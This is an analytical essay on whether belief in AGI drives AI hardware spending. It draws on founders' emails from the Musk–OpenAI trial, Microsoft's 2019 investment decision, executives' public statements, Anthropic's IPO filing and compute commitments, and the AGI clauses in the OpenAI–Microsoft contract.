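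A month later Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an email with the subject "The business of building AGI", which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He argued that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If a run takes longer, researchers lose track of what they are testing, and if it takes less time, "you'll just use a bigger model". By this reasoning, faster hardware leads to larger models. He wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost at most $18 million over the next year, and then increase hardware spending exponentially. He thought OpenAI could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He wrote that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, if someone had found the right algorithm.

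Sutskever's email is close to the evidence needed to show that sincere belief in AGI drives the growth of AI models, since he worked out a hardware budget from the goal of AGI and a rough date for it. He wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage", and compared OpenAI's chips with the roughly 100,000 he thought Google's main AI group had. But he was writing to OpenAI's largest donor and said the plan would need large amounts of capital, so the email may also have been a pitch for funding.

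OpenAI was aiming at AGI in both 2016 and 2017, but Sutskever made computing power the centre of the plan only in 2017, after experiments had shown what it could do. Those results changed the plan, and the goal of AGI determined how far the founders were willing to take it. They would have had no reason to think about $10 billion of hardware if they had only wanted to win at video games.

Even then, the founders wanted only limited funding at first. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money wouldn't make it move faster. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints the entry, which also records Musk's view that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the long-term target of $10 billion.

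The best private evidence for the fundraising version is an email that Brockman, an OpenAI founder, sent Musk in January 2018. He reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might really arrive within ten years, and that these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Brockman seems to have believed the forecast, but he was also trying to persuade Musk that OpenAI could survive, which gave him a reason to exaggerate. Two months later Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's go-between, described another kind of investor. She said four or five large companies were interested in backing OpenAI and seemed willing to do so "just for access reasons".

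Musk was unconvinced. That January, Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired at Tesla, sent him an analysis. Karpathy strongly suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. He pointed out that DeepMind had spent around $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, while Google's parent company had earned about $20 billion. OpenAI could not compete on donations, so Karpathy suggested attaching it to Tesla. Musk agreed, but OpenAI refused, and Musk left. In December 2018 he told the founders that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year "immediately or forget it".

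OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019 and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors. In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI repeated its 2015 goal of building AGI for everyone's benefit, but explained that it had needed to scale much faster than planned because computing investments across the field were growing exponentially.

These emails also give some support to the racing version, although the founders mostly reacted to Google's staff, chips and results rather than to its forecasts. Musk did fear what DeepMind intended to do with AGI, and wrote in 2016 that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". At OpenAI, technical results could prompt talk of AGI. Zilis reported in April 2018 that the program's rapid improvement at Dota was making people inside the company worry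 that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

Personal gain was another motive. Local News Matters reports that Musk's lawyer confronted Brockman with a journal entry from August 2017, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?", and that Brockman agreed his stake was now worth close to $30 billion. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions. In the same email, they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They could not tell after almost two years of working with him, and outsiders who try to infer his motives from his essays have much less evidence.

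### How Microsoft came to invest

In the summer of 2017, OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers for its Dota project. Altman put the cost at about $300 million at list prices, according to Windows Central, and told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the result would be the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI. Jason Zander, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, answered that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million in additional revenue. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI bought the computing from Google, which its founders had wanted to beat.

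In 2018 Nadella wrote to colleagues that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. TechCentral.ie reports that Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 of the court documents, reports that Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited the laboratory and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. In the most direct test of superintelligence talk in the record, Microsoft's leaders heard the forecast from a famous person and didn't pay.

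A year later they had changed their minds. On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email that later became public, with heavy redactions, as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Scott admitted that he had been highly dismissive when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing over "game-playing" stunts, but became worried when they applied the same infrastructure to language.

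His example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Microsoft had the published design, but its infrastructure was so inadequate that training a copy took about six months. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models before Microsoft caught up. One measure of Google Search's question answering had just risen by 10 percentage points, and Gmail's automatic completion was getting "scarily good". Scott concluded that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

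The readable parts of the email do not mention AGI. Scott bases his argument on what a competitor's larger models could already do, so it combines ordinary competition with measured returns to scale. Confino (2024) credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI, but Nadella may already have made up his mind, since he forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, as a good explanation of why he wanted "us to do this". If so, the fear of Google could have served partly to justify the investment to colleagues at Microsoft, just as critics suspect that AGI serves to justify such investment to the public.

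Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion that month. GeekWire reports that their reasons included Google's lead and gaps in Microsoft's own experience and talent. They also wanted a demanding customer on Azure, because serving one would show them what infrastructure to build. Hood expected the main financial return to come from Azure's revenue. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own AI.

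The board approved the investment, and within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer. OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, which had more than 500 times as many parameters as BERT-large. This is the best-documented case of an executive's reasons leading to a much larger model, and those reasons concerned Google's products and Microsoft's cloud business. But when the companies announced the deal in July 2019, Altman called the creation of AGI the most important technological development in human history. Anyone who read only the press release would give AGI far too much credit for Microsoft's decision.

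But AGI was still relevant. Scott wrote that OpenAI and its two rivals interested him because of "the scale of their ambition" and how it was driving everything from the design of data centres to chips and software. OpenAI's ambition was to build AGI, and it might not have wanted a computer of that size if its goal had been more modest.

Microsoft's later investments also had commercial conditions. Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI, recorded in 2022 that the goal people at the company cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft needed to see that revenue before it invested up to $10 billion more. Nadella feared depending too heavily on OpenAI. In April 2022 he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, as GeekWire reported from his testimony. IBM had let Microsoft, then a small supplier,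 provide the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business.

### A record chosen by litigants

The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without settling the dispute over the founders' motives. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original purpose. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, DW reported. Musk wrote that he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

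Both sides chose which documents to show. Musk's lawyers quoted a line from the notes of a 2017 call in which he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI then published a longer extract, in which he asked how to turn the non-profit into some kind of corporation. OpenAI's releases also contain many blacked-out passages. Because the dispute was about who had promised what to a charity, neither side had much reason to search for memos about why a model had a particular number of parameters. The absence of such memos from the exhibits therefore means very little.

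Emails from 2017 are better evidence than 2026 testimony about that year, because Musk and Altman each had a great deal to win or lose in court. Testimony from people outside the companies is weaker for a different reason, which is that they did not help make the decisions. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who appeared as an expert for Musk, said that the economic value of AGI gives companies a huge incentive to be first, but he was explaining the theory of a race.

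Even an honest and complete record could show only what people believed at the time and which reasons they gave one another, not what they would have spent otherwise. For example, Scott couldn't have told the court what Microsoft would have done if Google had never built BERT, because he doesn't know. Microsoft might have backed OpenAI a year later, after seeing GPT-2 improve, or it might have followed Gates and built its own models.

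### Public reasons and the budgets beside them

In public, executives mention superintelligence, customers and rivals in varying proportions. The table pairs prominent statements with spending decisions made at about the same time.

| Leader and statement | Spending decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, Google: earnings call, July 2024 | $13 billion of capital expenditure in the preceding quarter | Fear of falling behind |
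| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank: shareholders' meeting, June 2024 | Up to $40 billion for OpenAI, March 2025 | Superintelligence |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI: "Three Observations", February 2025 | Stargate, up to $500 billion over four years, January 2025 | Returns to scale on the way to AGI |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba: earnings call, February 2025 | 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, four days later | AGI |
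| Andy Jassy, Amazon: earnings call, February 2025 | About $100 billion of capital expenditure planned for 2025 | Customer demand |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta: "Personal Superintelligence", July 2025 | Forecast for 2025 narrowed to $66–72 billion the same day | Superintelligence |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI: "Abundant Intelligence", September 2025 | Plan with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts, one day earlier | Customer demand |

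In "Three Observations", Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each further step in intelligence would then require, say, ten times the resources of the one before. He argued that the value of each step grows even faster, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. The claim about resources resembles a scaling law, but the case for all the later spending depends on the claim about value, which has no such measurements behind it.

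Seven months later, in "Abundant Intelligence", he emphasised how quickly people's use of AI was growing and the choices OpenAI would face if it ran short of computing power. He suggested that with 10 gigawatts, AI might work out how to cure cancer or provide a personal tutor to every student. When people questioned that November how OpenAI could afford about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years, he wrote that he expected annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025 and reach hundreds of billions by 2030. He may hold all these views at once.

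Zuckerberg made the clearest public connection between a date for superintelligence and a budget. He wrote in his July 2025 letter that superintelligence was now in sight, and that September he said on the podcast *Access* that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in building too slowly. If superintelligence were possible in three years and Meta had built for five, he said, the company would be out of position for the most important technology in history. His argument combines sincere belief in superintelligence with some concern about losing a race. As in the calculation about a long shot, a closer date justifies more spending now.

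In October, Zuckerberg told investors that if superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the additional computing power in its existing business. Pichai had made nearly the same argument in July 2024, when he said that for Google the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, partly because it could find other uses for any surplus. Zuckerberg was preparing for superintelligence and Pichai was worried about Google's position, but both could spend heavily because they ran large advertising businesses that could absorb the cost of overinvesting.

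Meta bought many graphics chips in 2022, well before Zuckerberg talked about superintelligence, partly to compete with TikTok. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta had been short of chips when it was trying to catch up with TikTok in recommending short videos, so he ordered enough for that purpose and then doubled the order in case something else came along. The order later helped supply the chips for Meta's large language models.

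Son has talked about superintelligence for much longer. At a telecoms conference in February 2017, he predicted machines with an IQ of 10,000 within about thirty years and said this was why he was in a hurry to raise money and invest it. His Vision Fund, which raised nearly $100 billion, put large sums into the taxi company Uber and the office-rental company WeWork. In June 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders that bringing about superintelligence was the purpose of his life, and this time most of the new money went to OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reports that this included $30 billion in a round that closed in March 2026. Son believed strongly in superintelligence in both periods, but he began funding large language models only after they had worked.

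Wu's reasons broadened as Alibaba's cloud business grew. In February 2025 he called AGI the company's primary objective. At its cloud conference that September he said AGI was certain, called superintelligence the real goal and promised to add to the 380 billion yuan. Alibaba also presented a model with more than a trillion parameters there, though it must have decided on that size well before the speech. By November he was telling investors that Alibaba couldn't install servers fast enough to keep up with orders.

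Publicly announced spending figures deserve the same caution as OpenAI's first billion. At a White House dinner in September 2025, President Trump asked Zuckerberg how much Meta would invest in the United States. Zuckerberg answered at least $600 billion through 2028, and a microphone then caught him telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number Trump wanted. Zuckerberg later explained that he had briefed the president on two figures, for different periods, and had given the lower one.

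### Companies that spend without the talk

The companies whose leaders talk most about superintelligence don't spend the most on AI, which suggests that such talk isn't the main cause of the spending. Amazon's capital expenditure in 2025 was about $131 billion, compared with $72 billion at Meta. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, rarely speaks of superintelligence and usually explains the spending by saying that customers want more computing power than Amazon can supply. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery vehicles, but he said that most of it was for AI.

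Microsoft is a similar case. In February 2025 Nadella told Patel that a company declaring its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and proposed economic growth of 10% a year as a better test. Microsoft was then planning to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025. Nadella had a reason to play down such milestones, because the contract at the time let OpenAI cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that it had reached AGI. Still, his scepticism did not stop him from building. Michael Wetter, who handles Microsoft's corporate deals, testified in 2026 that the company's total spending related to OpenAI would exceed $100 billion by the end of June.

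These examples weaken the claim that leaders must believe in superintelligence, or talk about it, before their companies will spend enormous sums. They do less to weaken the claim that someone must believe in it or talk about it. Amazon built one of the largest clusters of AI chips in the world for its customer Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion on Azure. Jassy and Nadella can honestly point to customer demand, but part of that demand comes from laboratories whose own leaders expect AGI.

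Two of Google's leaders gave reasons for pursuing AI that suited their audiences, though each may have meant what he said. In 2024, Pichai reassured shareholders about the company's spending with a case that didn't depend on superintelligence. In February 2025, co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on the Gemini models that "the final race to A.G.I." had begun and urged them to work about 60 hours a week, according to an internal memo reported by *The New York Times*.

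Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within a few years, but in February 2026 he told Patel why he was buying less computing power than that forecast might seem to justify. He explained that a company has to order capacity a year or two before it needs it, and that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it committed to a trillion dollars of computing a year and its revenue came to only $800 billion. He was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it, so he based the budget on when he expected the revenue rather than on when he expected AGI.

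Safe Superintelligence, the company that Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, comes closest to isolating the effect of the goal. It announced that superintelligence would be its only product and that it would sell nothing until it had built it. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion the following spring, at a valuation of $32 billion. The company had no sales or product to attract investors, although Sutskever's reputation could explain much of the investment. The case shows that the goal can attract billions of dollars when someone with his reputation pursues it.

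In 2017 Sutskever argued that OpenAI needed far more hardware to reach AGI. By November 2025 he was still pursuing superintelligence but had concluded that new ideas mattered more than scale. He told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, though with big computers. He doubted that making everything 100 times larger would transform what AI could do. He also thought his company's $3 billion would go further than it seemed, because its larger competitors use much of their computing to serve customers.

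## What accounts, contracts and prospectuses show about the money

Safe Superintelligence has no customers, so it can spend only what investors give it. Anthropic once depended on investors nearly as much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, far too little to pay for leading models. Revenue then rose to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

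The figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, called an S-1 in the United States, which a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

### What the law does and doesn't check

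A chief executive who exaggerates on a podcast runs a much smaller legal risk than one who does so in a prospectus. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the prospectus misstates an important fact or is misleading because it leaves one out. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, so they have a reason to check the figures.

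The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on the document's accuracy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The check on accuracy is the threat of lawsuits, which works best for claims a court can verify, such as last quarter's sales or the size of a signed contract. Courts are more lenient about opinions and forecasts that a company sincerely holds and surrounds with warnings. A company therefore takes much less legal risk by writing "We believe that AI will cure cancer" than by stating a false revenue figure.

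Risk warnings are weaker evidence of what a company believes. Shareholders can sue Anthropic if it leaves out a danger that materialises, but not if it warns of something that never happens, so lawyers include almost everything they can think of. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and traces the prospectus back to the railway manias, when the people who needed protection were also investors. A warning about human extinction in such a document shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought it prudent to include one, but not how likely Anthropic's leaders think extinction is, or whether the possibility affects their budget.

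### Who has paid for Anthropic's computing so far

Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Parekh notes that by then the company's revenue had grown by 1,368% in a year and its computing costs by 300%. Anthropic reported an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, its first in the six quarters that the S-1 covers.

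Anthropic's headline loss for the first half of 2026, $80.7 billion, is mostly an accounting effect. The company had raised money with notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss, although no cash left its accounts. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

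Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. So it had used about $9 billion of investors' money, while its revenue since the start of 2023 was about $21 billion. The comparison is rough because revenue and cash don't arrive at the same time, but it suggests that customers had paid for most of what Anthropic had spent by then. Investors paid first, when there was hardly any revenue, so their investments in 2023 can only have been based on a forecast.

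In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic blamed the loss on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost it much more than capacity reserved years ahead. It also admitted that it had underestimated its computing needs in the past (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). If Anthropic had built early because it expected superintelligence, it should have had spare capacity. Instead, it had to rent extra at a premium, which suggests that its sales grew faster than it expected.

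Anthropic's accounts show that revenue can pay for a great deal of computing, but they reveal little about the size of its models. Its chief architect said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its capacity would need about 69 million hours to do that many. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million, or 2.5% of the $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter. Most of the bill must have gone to experiments, reinforcement learning, very large unreleased models or answering customers.

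### Six totals for one set of contracts

Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing than it has used so far, but reporters disagreed about how much it has promised to buy. The S-1 of 26 October left the total blank, so each reporter added up the contracts differently.

Reports give different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) added $417 billion of capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027 to $125–150 billion that starts between 2028 and 2031. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts worth $630 billion. Mills put the commitments at $750 billion. Parekh listed them by partner and got about $800 billion, which Mowshowitz (2026) also uses in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic then gave its own total in the amendment of 2 November and raised it on 10 November. The latest figure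 is $900.9 billion, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | Capacity starting in 2026–27 and in 2028–31, without $125.2 billion of leases for data centres dedicated to Anthropic |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven service agreements and equipment leases |
| $750 billion | Mills | Computing commitments, without a breakdown |
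| About $800 billion | Parekh | Commitments added up by partner |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's total for purchases and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same total, eight days later |

The lowest total, $417 billion, leaves out the leases for the dedicated data centres and may also leave out contracts with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion. Adding both gives $788–813 billion, close to the $800 billion figure, though this may count some of the SpaceX money twice. The remaining gap of about $100 billion probably reflects contracts that Anthropic signed or enlarged in October. For example, its commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion in the first filing to $121.3 billion a week later.

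Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up the minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. But Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver, so a delay in opening a data centre also delays payment.

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that they can leave at any time. But Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. About 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months.

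### How fast would revenue have to grow?

Suppose Anthropic's revenue grows smoothly from its third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year. If it grows by a fraction *g* each year, the total revenue over *T* years is

$67.8 billion × ((1 + *g*)^*T* − 1) / ln(1 + *g*).

The table shows how long this total takes to reach $900.9 billion, and how long it takes if only half of revenue is available for computing, which is close to the share in the second quarter of 2026.

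| Revenue growth per year | Years, using all revenue | Years, using half of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3 | 26.6 |
| 10% | 8.6 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 100% | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The contract payments due by the end of 2030 would be difficult to meet at 10% growth, although that rate looks comfortable over the full term to 2045. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. At 10% growth, half of Anthropic's revenue until then would come to about $178 billion, leaving a gap of $274 billion. All the cash it held in June and the $79 billion it raised by selling shares would not cover that gap.

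Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 59% a year, to about $390 billion in 2030, for half of it to cover the bills due by then. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took ten years to increase its revenue from $75 billion to about $400 billion. If Anthropic also put $200 billion of its cash towards the bills, its revenue would need to grow by only 27% a year, to about $167 billion in 2030.

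The shareholders need more revenue than the suppliers do. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, with 40–50% of it left after the direct costs of serving customers. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, a valuation of $1.5 trillion would require about $540–700 billion, or growth of 73–86% a year.

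There is no sharp line at which the plan starts to need something like AGI, but revenue doubling every year is a reasonable place to draw one. At that rate, Anthropic would end 2030 with revenue of about $1.3 trillion a year, while the research firm Gartner expected the whole world to spend about $1.4 trillion on software in 2026. Much of Anthropic's revenue would have to come from money that employers now spend on wages, so its models would have to do a large part of the employees' work. Growth of 27% a year would require only a very successful software business, and 59% would require one of the most successful businesses in history, which is a bold forecast but doesn't require AGI.

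The example favors Anthropic in one respect, because it assumes that existing contracts cover all the company's needs until 2030, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and more than twelvefold in a year, so an investor could assume a severe slowdown and still arrive at 59%. Anthropic expects growth to slow, possibly significantly, and quarterly growth had already fallen from 144% in the second quarter.

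Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a pessimistic scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If it still does, he thinks revenue will probably grow a good deal faster than the contracts require. But he said this before Anthropic signed the SpaceX contracts and most of the leases for its own data centres, so the margin may be smaller now.

### What Anthropic tells investors about powerful AI

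The S-1 also contains a letter from Anthropic's founders, which readers have interpreted in opposite ways. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the founders' belief that AI will "profoundly accelerate" progress in biology and medicine, potentially curing cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. The founders also warn of biological weapons, surveillance states and greater economic disruption than earlier technologies caused. Turner concludes that the company is asking investors to believe in something much larger than software. Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing closely, thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

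Both readings are fair, because a founders' letter is meant to attract investors and a risk section is meant to limit the company's liability to them. Amodei's writing is more specific than either. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he suggested that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The founders' sentence about curing diseases includes the word "potentially" and gives no date. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Amodei has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The filing warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. When the same people write under legal liability, they make similar claims but leave out most of the numbers.

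According to Mowshowitz, the ambitious idea of using AI to build better AI, or "closing the loop", is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Its models already write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. The company warns that a flaw in one model could spread to its successors. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's admission that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards.

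Anthropic updated this part of the filing twice in two weeks. On 2 November it added that it might "imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

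This is stronger evidence of sincere belief than a speech would be, because Amodei and his colleagues have described self-improving AI to people who can sue them and have tied the company's survival to it. The passage also supports the racing version of the causal claim, since Anthropic's stated fear is that a rival will build self-improving AI first. But it includes no definite claim about model size. AI systems that do research would need computing power to run experiments, and they might use it to find smaller models that work as well. Anthropic's closest statement about scale, which Forlini quotes, is that frontier models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", but a company that expected only better office software could have written the same sentence.

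The beliefs of Anthropic's founders will still matter after the sale. Their special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most questions that shareholders decide, although a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance profit against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Shareholders who want a smaller computing budget will therefore struggle to impose one.

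### SpaceX rents its chips to a rival

SpaceX went public in June 2026, a few months after it took over xAI, so its prospectus covers Musk's AI business as well as his rockets. Anthropic's filing shows that it now pays for part of that AI business. Between May and October 2026, Forlini reports, Anthropic signed contracts with SpaceX that are worth up to $120.5 billion and run through 2029. If Anthropic uses all the capacity they cover, it will pay SpaceX more than $30 billion a year on average, over twice OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

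The contracts include chips in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, the data centres that xAI built to train Grok. Musk had promised AGI from a giant Grok model, and his company then rented part of the hardware to a competitor. If he expected that hardware to produce superintelligence soon, $120.5 billion would be a very low rent. Perhaps he had more chips than his researchers could use, or needed the money to pay for the next data centre. Either way, capacity built in the hope of AGI ended up serving ordinary demand, much as Pichai and Zuckerberg said theirs would.

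Capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, is a poor way to compare AI developers. Anthropic's was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 because it rents nearly everything. Tully contrasts this with SpaceX, whose capital expenditure is growing rapidly. Anthropic rents some of what SpaceX builds, so this appears as investment in SpaceX's accounts and as a running cost in Anthropic's.

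### OpenAI's losses and the Stargate figures

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, although PitchBook notes that it filed for a share sale in June 2026. Its 2025 accounts became public through a leak to the journalist Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified them. They record revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft.

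The gap between spending and revenue has narrowed relative to sales but remains large. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent about $1.03. In December Fortune, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

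More than half of what OpenAI spends comes from investors, lenders or suppliers who expect it to earn much more later. Its accounts therefore fit the fundraising version of the claim better than Anthropic's do. But Anthropic was in a worse position early in 2025, when it spent two and a half times its revenue on computing alone, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's lenders may simply expect it to do the same.

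OpenAI's announced spending figures have depended on the audience. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and their partners promised up to $500 billion over four years for Stargate's data centres, with $100 billion to start immediately. Later that year, OpenAI's public commitments reached about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Then in February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The periods differ, but the annual average falls from $175 billion to about $120 billion. OpenAI gave the lower figure to the investors it was asking for money, which counts against the idea that companies raise money by making their plans sound as big as possible.

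### Lenders who don't need to believe

The companies that build the data centres have taken on much of the risk. In February 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital expenditure that year, up from $131 billion in 2025. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment helps to justify that spending, but Amazon has to build the capacity before Anthropic pays for it.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers also invest in it. In its May 2026 funding round, Anthropic received $15 billion from large cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested. Critics call such deals circular, because the supplier's money can return to it as revenue. But the $15 billion is only about 5% of the $276 billion in minimum payments that Anthropic owes the three cloud companies. Nearly all the rest has to come from customers or other investors.

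Debt spreads the risk further. Forkast describes $71 billion of borrowing for Anthropic's chips that does not appear on its balance sheet. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged for separate companies to borrow the money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees part of their future value to the lenders behind about $30 billion of the safest debt. Those lenders can turn to Broadcom if Anthropic stops paying, so if they trust Broadcom, they don't have to believe in superintelligence or even in Anthropic's sales.

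Each step therefore replaces a forecast about AI with a promise from a larger company. Someone still bears the risk that demand will fall short, but it becomes hard to tell who. In its Financial Stability Report of November 2026, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters. It said the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and warned that trouble in one part of the system could spread to others. The Bank was concerned about whether AI would deliver the profits needed to justify share prices, a risk that exists whether investors were hoping for superintelligence or for more subscriptions.

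### When AGI was a contract term

For several years, a 2019 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached AGI, and gave Microsoft no rights to technology beyond that point. OpenAI could therefore gain by declaring AGI early.

The leaked $100 billion profit test protected Microsoft's investment by making it much harder for OpenAI to declare early that it had built AGI and end the licence. However capable its model was, OpenAI would have had to show that the model could earn that much profit, and in 2025 the company's losses exceeded its revenue.

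In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. A very large sum therefore depended on how a few experts interpreted a term with no agreed definition.

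OpenAI and Microsoft removed that condition in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a fixed limit, regardless of how far its technology progresses. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Altman may expect AGI before either date and Nadella may not, but they no longer have to agree about it to calculate what OpenAI owes.

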